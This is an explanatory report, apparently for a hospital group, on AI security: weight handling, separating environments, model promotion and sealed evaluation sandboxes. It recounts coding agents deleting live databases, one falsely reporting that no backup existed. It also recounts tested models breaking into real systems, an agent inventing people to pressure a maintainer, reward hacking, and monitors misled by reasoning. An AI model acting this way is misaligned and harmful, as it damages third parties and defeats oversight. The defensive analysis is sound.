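Proving that a model is anonymous is also difficult. If the group tries to extract 1,000 randomly chosen letters and fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 6,000 of the two million letters, and someone might develop a better attack later.

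The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 add that the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. A company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must assess whether the data is anonymous from the hospital's point of view, so a cloud provider in that role cannot rely on the argument that it could never identify a patient from the weights. An independent research institute that receives data for its own purposes is judged by what it could find out itself. The public consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and EU negotiations on a wider reform could still change the definition of personal data.

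The same question applies to the group's base model, because its developer trained it on web pages full of names. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still holds personal data, regulators should consider whether the later user made an appropriate assessment. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

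The group should assume that its model's weights are personal data and host them as it would host the letters. This adds little burden in production, which the group already plans to run in its own data centre. It does rule out some shortcuts, such as publishing the model for other hospitals to download or sending the weights to an uncertified testing company.

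## Separating development, training, deployment and production

The hospital group will bring its new weights back from the rented servers, test them and then use them to draft letters. Under R12, each phase gets its own environment.

ANSSI gives two reasons for separating these environments. Different people usually need access to each one, and separation limits an attacker's lateral movement. Software engineers have long had a third reason, that experiments go wrong. For example, a developer testing a script that deletes old patient records should be able to delete only fictitious ones.

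### Four kinds of isolation

ANSSI lists four ways to keep environments apart. Each closes a route that the other three leave open.

| Kind | What ANSSI suggests | What can happen if only this one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A physically or logically separate network for each environment | An intruder on a developer's machine can contact the production servers and try known software flaws on them |
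| Machines | Separate physical servers or hypervisors | An intruder breaks out of a development virtual machine and takes over the production one beside it |
| Storage | Separate storage hardware or disks, or at least a logical division | A clean-up script deletes live files, or an intruder swaps the weights that production will load at its next restart |
| Accounts and secrets | Separate user and administrator accounts with different credentials | A password stolen in development opens production |

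A logical division uses software rules to separate systems on shared equipment, as when a firewall blocks traffic between two networks that use the same cables. One wrong rule can undo the division, but it costs less than separate hardware, and for GPUs the difference is large. At 3 euros an hour each, a second pair of GPUs for testing would cost the group about 52,600 euros a year if it ran all the time, or about 8,100 euros if the group rented it only for two weeks of tests every three months.

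Renting the training servers from another company already separates the networks, machines and storage, but not the accounts if staff log in to the provider with their ordinary hospital password. ANSSI advises against a similar arrangement, saying that AI systems hosted on the internet should not use any of the organisation's internal directories to check logins.

### How much separation helps

Suppose that an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into development in any given year, 5% for training and 2% for production. The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible, since developers install a lot of outside software and administrators usually restrict production the most. On a flat network, which has no internal barriers, an intruder who gets in anywhere can reach production. Production escapes only if all three environments do, so its yearly risk is

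1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.162, or about 16%.

Now suppose that the group separates the environments, and an intruder in development or training gets across to production one time in ten. The risk falls to

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.1) × 0.98 = 0.035, or about 3.5%.

Perfect barriers would bring it down to 2%, the risk of a direct break-in, so even fairly leaky ones provide most of the benefit. (An intruder could also go from development to training and on to production, which adds about a tenth of a percentage point.)

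The calculation assumes that the break-ins are independent, and that an intruder's chance of crossing a barrier doesn't depend on how they got in. Shared credentials break this assumption. Suppose 30% of intruders find a password in development or training that also works in production. They always get across, while the others still succeed one time in ten, so the overall chance of crossing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%. Production's yearly risk more than doubles, to 7.4%. If every intruder finds such a password, the risk goes back to 16%, however much the group spent on separate networks and servers. An unpatched flaw in software that all the environments run has a similar effect, because the intruder can use it again at each barrier.

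### One database for everything

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service where users describe a program and an AI agent writes it. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

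According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, so a command the agent ran during development acted directly on live data. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that no backup existed, but he got the data back. The app was only a demonstration, but the data was real, and Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

A written instruction to change nothing works only if the agent follows it, whereas a database account without permission to delete would have blocked the command regardless.

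Soon afterwards, Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and production. Replit says its agent can now edit the development database but not the production one. To answer questions about live data, the agent uses a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags changes to the database's structure that could delete data, offers a trial run on a temporary copy, and waits for the user's approval before changing the production database. Under the earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's accident.

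### Similar accidents in 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 even though it had a separate test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where companies test new versions before release. When a credential didn't match, the agent searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, whom The Daily WTF quotes, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to tell the cloud provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

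Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Crane complained that Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and by its account the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. It already offered tokens limited to one project and environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that customers could easily create a much more powerful token without realising. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to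 both.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post from July about a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database. The agent ran a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure using a scratch database, which the tool empties first. The agent gave the tool the live database's address for this purpose, and all 22 tables were lost. The developer could restore most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

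*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, March 2026) describes how a setup mistake on engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop left his automation unable to distinguish the real system from spare copies. The coding agent Claude Code then destroyed a live website's network, services and database. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev restore the data. Nolan also cites a Financial Times report that part of Amazon's own cloud failed the previous December after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes. Amazon called the failure a user error.

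Most of these accounts come from the people who lost the data or the companies that sold them the tools, so they can't show how common such accidents are. In each of the four database cases, which involved no attack, the agent had or found a way to change production from wherever it was working. For a hospital, separate credentials are therefore the part of R12 to get right first, and they also cost the least. Any token that a developer or an agent can read should work in only one environment, and a different account should control the backups.

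### Moving a model into production

Separation can't be complete, because production needs the model that training produced. An intruder who alters the weights in the training environment doesn't have to break into production, because the organization itself will copy them there. RAND gives this as a reason to control development tightly, since a weakness there can spread to production.

Promotion is the controlled transfer of a checked model, dataset or program from one environment to the next. Say the group has trained version 4 of its letter model. Promotion could go like this:

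1. **Build.** A program on a dedicated machine collects the new weights, the reviewed code, the settings and fixed versions of the outside software, and assembles them into one package. Nobody assembles a package by hand on a laptop.
2. **Scan.** Other programs look for known flaws in the outside software, passwords left in the code and unsafe file formats.
3. **Sign.** The build machine signs the package, so that later steps can detect any change.
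4. **Test.** In the deployment environment, testers try to break into the system and make the model misbehave. Doctors check the quality of its letters.
5. **Approve.** Two people read the results and sign the package again. At least one of them did no work on version 4.
6. **Release.** The production machines fetch the package, check both signatures and start version 4 on a single ward. The other wards follow a week later.
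7. **Roll back.** If the letters get worse, an administrator switches back to version 3, which the group has kept complete and ready to run.

The package needs two signatures because the first shows only that it came from the group's build machine. If production accepted packages with only that signature, somebody could release a version that had failed its tests.

In step 6, production fetches the package itself. If the build machine pushed it, that machine would need an account in production, which an intruder who took over the machine could also use. P-SSCRM's *E.3.2 Environmental separation*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, recommends that remote access to build machines be rare, logged and approved by several people. ANSSI wants releases to go through a separate administration network, from workstations that staff use for nothing else.

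Test results also need protection. In one of ANSSI's attack scenarios, an intruder takes over an outside testing service and sends a false result to the release software. If the group uses such a service, it should check the service's signature on each report and keep a few tests of its own secret from the service.

Promoting a model to production is harder than promoting ordinary software because nobody can review the changes directly. A colleague can read ten lines of code that a programmer has altered, but fine-tuning may slightly change all 70 billion of a model's weights, and nobody can tell what those changes do by reading them. Reviewers have to rely on tests and on records of what went into the training. A model with a well-hidden backdoor can pass every test, so a clean result is no reason to relax the security of the training environment.

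Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar controls on what goes into training. Anthropic trains its models partly on exercises with automatic scoring, and by spring 2026 its staff were producing these faster than they could check them. In April the company began a roughly month-long freeze on all changes to the exercises in use. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and required each repaired exercise to pass a new check before it could be used in training. Human approval was the weak point because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, which kept faulty exercises in use for longer.

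Anthropic also reports that in February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. Engineers returned to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the tasks and continued from there. The hospital group should likewise save its weights at intervals during the training week so that it can roll back if needed. At 140 gigabytes each, daily copies will take up about a terabyte.

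A rollback doesn't undo what the model has already done. Patients will have gone home with letters that version 4 drafted, so the group should record which version wrote each letter. It should also check in advance that version 3 still works with the current document store. If version 4 needed a new search index, the group has to keep the old one until it is sure it won't go back.

### Model files that can run code

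The scan checks file formats because some model files, like those in Microsoft's exposed storage account, can run code when somebody loads them. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in data format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. One type of instruction makes Python call a named function with given inputs, which is useful for restoring complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. When somebody loads the file, the command runs with that person's permissions, before anyone uses the model. The file can still contain good weights, so the model may work normally afterwards, with no sign of the attack.

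A safetensors file contains only numbers and a header describing them, preceded by the header's length. For example, the header might list a block of weights called "output" that has four rows and two columns of 16-bit numbers and occupies the first 16 bytes of the data. The loading program copies those 16 bytes into memory as eight numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't use the file to request one.

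ANSSI recommends formats like safetensors and wants organisations to forbid pickle (R6). Scanners can search pickle files for a list of dangerous functions, but an attacker can look for one that isn't listed. If the group needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it should convert the file on a temporary virtual machine with no network connection, credentials or patient data, then delete the machine. Converting the file means loading it, which will run any malicious command it contains.

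A model stored in a safe format can still be unsafe. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so safetensors stores it like any other weights. Some publishers also supply separate program files that their model needs, and these can contain any code.

### Retraining

ANSSI strongly advises against retraining a model in production (R21) and says organisations should, as far as possible, avoid continuous learning, in which a model learns from live inputs. It expects most models to need no regular changes. When a model does need retraining, organisations should start again in the training environment with selected and tested data. They can retrain on a fixed schedule, when performance falls below a threshold, when the data is out of date, or on request.

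If the hospital's model updated itself every night from doctors' corrections, Monday's test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves on Tuesday. ANSSI also wants regular checks that the weights haven't changed, but a hash would change whether the cause was learning or tampering. The production machines would need permission to overwrite the weights, and an intruder on those machines would gain that permission too. The machines would also need far more memory to train the model than to run it. And if a doctor habitually wrote the wrong dose, the model would learn from the mistake without anyone reviewing it first.

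The argument for continuous learning is that the system adapts sooner. Suppose that a new type of fraud costs a bank 20,000 euros a day until its detector learns to recognise it. If the bank retrains once a month and tests for three days, the fraud runs for about 18 days on average and costs 360,000 euros. A detector that learned from each confirmed fraud immediately could avoid most of that cost, but so could retraining every day in a separate environment. With four hours of automatic tests, the delay would average 16 hours and cost about 13,000 euros, so learning in production would save at most another 13,000 euros per type of fraud. Criminals could also manipulate a detector that learns in production by making many legitimate payments that resemble the fraud they are planning, which would teach it to ignore that fraud.

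Daily retraining fits awkwardly with another of ANSSI's rules, which requires somebody to approve each retraining. A bank could approve the procedure once, use each day's model if it passes fixed tests, and require a person's decision only when a result looks unusual. The European standards body ETSI is more permissive. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) doesn't discourage continuous learning, but it requires developers to check and clean the data again whenever that learning produces a revised model.

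The hospital does not need such speed, because the form of a discharge letter changes slowly. New treatment guidelines can go into the look-up store the same day, without retraining.

### Real data in development

Many organisations forbid real customer or patient data in development, where security is usually looser. Programmers can still build ordinary software under this rule. For example, an appointment system developed with invented patients will work just as well with real ones. A model's behaviour, however, comes from the data it is trained on. IANS's *Why AI Pushes CISOs to Rethink Production Data Policies* (2025), advice from a security research firm, distinguishes projects that produce a model, which need real data, from those that produce a process, which can use synthetic or anonymised data.

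The test identifies the conflict, though it is a little too simple, since the hospital may manage with stripped letters or without fine-tuning. Data scientists also need to look at the data they train on. If training fails on one badly formatted letter out of two million, somebody has to find that letter and read it.

IANS recommends raising the security of the training environment to production level instead of lowering the protection of the data. It also recommends deleting the data automatically when training ends. It warns that other teams will ask for the same exception. Application developers want test data all the time, so their copies would never be deleted. IANS suggests running a development version of the model inside the production environment and letting these developers query it, so they can build software around the model without holding the weights. Look-up systems need extra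 care because they can return real documents word for word.

ANSSI goes further and asks for the development environment to be as secure as production (R10). Staff should use separate accounts and workstations for privileged work, with temporary credentials and no more access than the task needs. Defined operations, such as changing a dataset or connecting a new application, need approval.

The main drawback of keeping these environments apart is the time it takes. If ten developers each lose 20 minutes a day to extra logins and waiting for approvals, that comes to about 730 hours over 220 working days, or about 44,000 euros at 60 euros an hour. Developers who find the rules too slow may also work around them, for example by keeping an access token in a file.

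The hospital group can reduce the effort required because it already plans to keep real letters out of development. It can give two data scientists a workspace inside the training environment, where they can read letters but not copy them out. Development then needs the same controls as production on who can change code, but the rules on who can read the invented letters could be looser. This falls slightly short of R10, which doesn't distinguish between changing code and reading data, but it focuses effort where an intruder could do harm.

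### Anthropic's hardening of its clusters

Anthropic has given the most detailed recent account of an AI laboratory tightening these controls. In early April 2026 its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its access controls were not built for. It now also has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems.

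By the end of August, Anthropic reported these changes, among others:

- Its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.
- Fewer people and programs have standing (permanent) access to systems that hold weights or customer data.
- Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- It has retired old configurations and some services that different parts of the company shared.
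- It records more of what happens on each machine, so that staff can notice unexpected behaviour as it occurs.

Many organisations filter incoming traffic carefully but let most outgoing traffic through. An intruder inside a training server can then send the weights out over an ordinary connection. A cluster that blocks outbound traffic by default can contact only the destinations on an approved list. The hospital group's training server might need three: the storage holding the letters, the key service and an internal copy of the software it uses. The list should specify the group's own storage account, not the cloud provider's whole storage service, because otherwise the intruder could open an account with the same provider and copy the weights there. However, any program that tries to download something from anywhere else during training will fail until somebody adds an exception.

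Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Very few organisations could do this, but a hospital can copy the first two measures with settings it already has.

This description comes from Anthropic, which doesn't say how many accounts lost access or give results from attempted break-ins before and after the changes. The changes also didn't prevent its models from entering outside systems during tests, incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Those tests ran in another company's environment, and Anthropic says its internal security was not a factor.

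### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard that companies often use to show customers that they manage security well, has for years required organisations to separate development, testing and production. It is a general standard, and its controls don't mention model training. ETSI's standard is specific to AI. In the United States, NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay for discussion at a workshop.

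| | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST's January 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Companies can obtain a certificate, and may leave out a control if they justify it | European standard since December 2025 | Discussion draft with no binding requirements |
| Environments | Separate and secure development, testing and production | Dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls to keep them separate | Lists separate test environments and system partitioning as possible additions |
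| Accounts | Restrict and manage privileged access | Give the least access needed | Consider a unique identity for each training, serving and monitoring program |
| Real data | Select, protect and manage test data | Keep non-public training data in the training and development environments only | Lists using less personal data in testing and training as a possible addition |
| Changes | Follow a change-control procedure | Test before release; major updates should get new security tests | Analyse how a change affects the model's behaviour |

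Of the three, only ETSI's standard currently sets firm rules for AI environments. Its requirement for dedicated environments uses "shall", which in ETSI's documents means that an organisation must comply to claim that it meets the standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard is looser than ANSSI's guide in allowing real training data in development as well as training environments. It also doesn't explicitly require separate machines, storage and accounts, so two companies could comply with very different degrees of separation.

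NIST is behind schedule. It planned to publish a full draft of the first overlay by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page under its new official name, still had only the January outline. That outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. The overlay for adapting generative models, which the hospital would need, is due later.

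The outline also suggests that data theft may do less harm during development and training, where ordinary IT measures may be able to prevent it. ANSSI would probably dispute this assumption. The outline applies its control against data theft only to later stages, but ANSSI's priority makes more sense for the hospital, because the training environment is the only place that holds every letter in readable form.

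A hospital that buys a letter-drafting system will often see an ISO certificate in the supplier's offer. The certificate may cover only the supplier's offices and the live service, so the hospital should ask whether it also covers the machines that trained the model. The hospital should also ask whether anybody can log in to those machines and to production with the same account.

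## Isolating the environments where models are tested

The hospital group tests its letter model on machines separate from those that serve the wards. That separation is enough while the model only writes text. Suppose the group now wants an agent that also books follow-up appointments and emails letters to family doctors. The model in an agent writes a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. If the group tests the agent on a machine connected to the real mail server, one mistake could send a patient's letter to the wrong doctor.

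An agent under test needs an evaluation environment that contains its actions. AI laboratories have two more reasons to build one. They test models before release, when nobody yet knows what the models can do, and they often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the finished product so that they can measure the model itself. The barriers between development, training and production mostly keep intruders out, but a barrier around a test also has to keep the model's actions in.

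Testers usually run an AI agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A container alone makes a weak sandbox, so careful testers use virtual machines. But even a flawless virtual machine won't contain an agent if the machine's network connection is open.

### Connected by mistake

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's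 systems.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were connected to the internet.

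In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company with the same name as a real one. It instead got into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, put malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it before the site removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

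Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed at the time, although the earliest of these runs took place in April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations four days later. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

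The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. This barrier did hold, but it protected Anthropic and not the three outside organisations.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody saw the problem. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most tests it ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

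Anthropic reported on 9 September that its July review had missed a fourth incident, because its search for runs with internet access had overlooked a set of records. Staff found the records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in another exercise from the same partner. That made seven runs in all, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

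Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Using Claude to check Claude is slightly awkward, but the scan found every incident Anthropic already knew about.

### Connected on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a similar incident that summer, although its network was set up as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters.

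AISI used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break through. No such barrier separated the agents from people and organisations outside AISI. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

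The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

A check of the network settings would have revealed the fault in Anthropic's tests, but not the problem in AISI's, where the connection was working as intended. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access. It is also giving its cybersecurity tests the finer network controls that all its other tests already had, and adding live monitoring that can block an action.

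### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. The models had been told they were offline, so, according to Anthropic, they treated real systems as simulated. Anthropic still thought Mythos 5 had gone too far.

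By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September it named the alignment problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, because that claim was based only on what the models had written about themselves.

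The September report supports the change with experiments. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results that the model had received during its incident, each without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident.

In another experiment, researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and edited the preceding result to look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of the edited replays, a similar share to before. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always dropped its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated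 way to do the same thing.

These results are limited because other AI models graded most of the answers and simulated some of the surroundings, and because Anthropic was investigating its own product. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, which gives METR access to the records and staff.

The September account is better supported than the July one, but the two are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The experiments rule out an easier substitute for sealing them, which is to trust the model to notice the mistake and stop. Monitoring the model's written reasoning is not a full substitute either. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the records, the ones that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review the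 reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that as true. A firewall that blocks outbound traffic is not open to this error, because it doesn't use the reasoning to decide what to block.

### Rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to them, and says it follows them too. Four of the rules concern isolation:

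1. The sandbox has no internet access by default.
2. Its only outside connection goes to the model's API, the interface through which programs send text to the model and receive its replies.
3. The keys to that API stay outside the sandbox.
4. The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.

An outside tester's sandbox can't be completely cut off, because the tester doesn't normally receive the model's weights. The model runs on the developer's servers and the sandbox holds the machines for the exercise, so every command and result has to travel between them.

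Anyone who has an API key can use it to query the model. If the key were in a file inside the sandbox, an agent that found it could send its own queries outside the tester's control. One way to avoid this is to run a small relay program just outside the sandbox. The relay adds the key to requests from inside and forwards them to one address only. It can also keep a log that nothing in the sandbox can alter.

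To check the fourth rule, a script inside the sandbox could try to contact a dozen outside addresses by different routes. The test would start only if every attempt failed and the API still responded. The check takes perhaps a minute, and the test may last ten hours or more. The tester has to repeat the check before every test because a colleague may have changed a firewall rule since the last one.

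Such a script checks only the routes its author thought of. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to have the model itself test the sandbox before the real test. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

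The remaining rules concern the exercise itself. The table compares the main ones with what happened in the summer's tests.

| Rule | Anthropic's three July incidents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Connected by mistake | Connected on purpose |
| Verify the configuration | No thorough check of every route out | Nothing to find, since the connection was intended |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | In two incidents, the model went online after trouble reaching its target | In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that no permitted solution existed |
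| State what is in scope | The prompt set no limits on where to look | The prompt did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone |
| Monitor live and end runs that go out of scope | Staff found the incidents in a later review | General monitoring raised the alarm after up to three days |

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction applies whether or not the connection works, but a model that has been told it has no access and then finds a working connection has a reason to think the connection is fake.

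Instructions become less effective as a model takes more turns. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. These runs involved hundreds of actions, so an instruction at the top of the prompt is useful but unreliable as a way to keep the model within scope.

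The August rules apply to cybersecurity tests and allow internet access if Anthropic and the tester find that they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. Other tests soon turned out to need isolation too. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around data access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

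Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. This followed four cases of unintended behaviour by Claude models during evaluations. One involved an invented tip to the police, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers.

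The hospital group can isolate its tests more strictly than an outside tester can, and more cheaply. It runs a downloaded model on its own machines, so its test environment needs no outside connection, not even to an API. The group would give the agent a copy of the appointment system filled with invented patients, and a mail server that accepts letters without delivering them. It could then read the letters to see which would have gone to the wrong doctor.

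### Reinforcement-learning environments

Developers also use environments like these for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts automatically scored exercises and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A hole in the sandbox is worse here than in a test, because if a model gets a high score by going through it, training will teach the model to do so again.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. For its evaluations, it had built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave the sandbox. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Training needed a modified version because a model can learn from how the classifier responds. If blocked attempts score zero and undetected ones receive full reward, training will favour attempts that the classifier misses.

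Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments stayed closed pending human review, and others pending an updated classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or pausing some work but that neither was stopping.

Anthropic suspects that faulty training environments contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

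The experiment shows that bad environments can produce this behaviour, but the exposure was concentrated, because Anthropic had picked all 80 environments for their faults. Anthropic later found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning did not become more common as training went on in the training runs it examined. Anthropic also found that adding exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced such reasoning.

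Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful. Anthropic has since added technical measures to prevent such training.

### Whether sealed tests are realistic enough

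AISI left the connection open because real attackers use the internet, so a model that fails in a sealed sandbox might succeed outside it. A developer could then release the model in the false belief that it was safe. Sealed tests can also miss bad behaviour. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, which is in effect what the open connection accidentally created.

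The people who bore the risk had not agreed to take part. The maintainer of a software project faced pressure from invented people, and AISI admits that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

Testers can also get much of the realism of the internet without a live connection. They can keep an internal copy of software libraries for agents that need to download tools, and fill the sandbox with copies of websites and invented companies. The variety of the live internet and the people on it are harder to imitate, so sealed tests will probably keep underestimating some abilities.

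A sealed test can reproduce harmful behaviour once testers know what to look for. Anthropic later rebuilt parts of the incidents in a sealed environment, and in one exercise Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would do on the real internet.

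The objection justifies some exceptions but is a weak argument for open access by default. A tester who needs the live internet can allow access to a short list of destinations, have a person watch, and stop the run as soon as the model takes a step out of scope. This makes the test slower and slightly less realistic, but that seems better than experimenting on strangers.

### The European Commission's inquiries

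The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from them. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

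It is unclear whether the Act applies at all. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach in these cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

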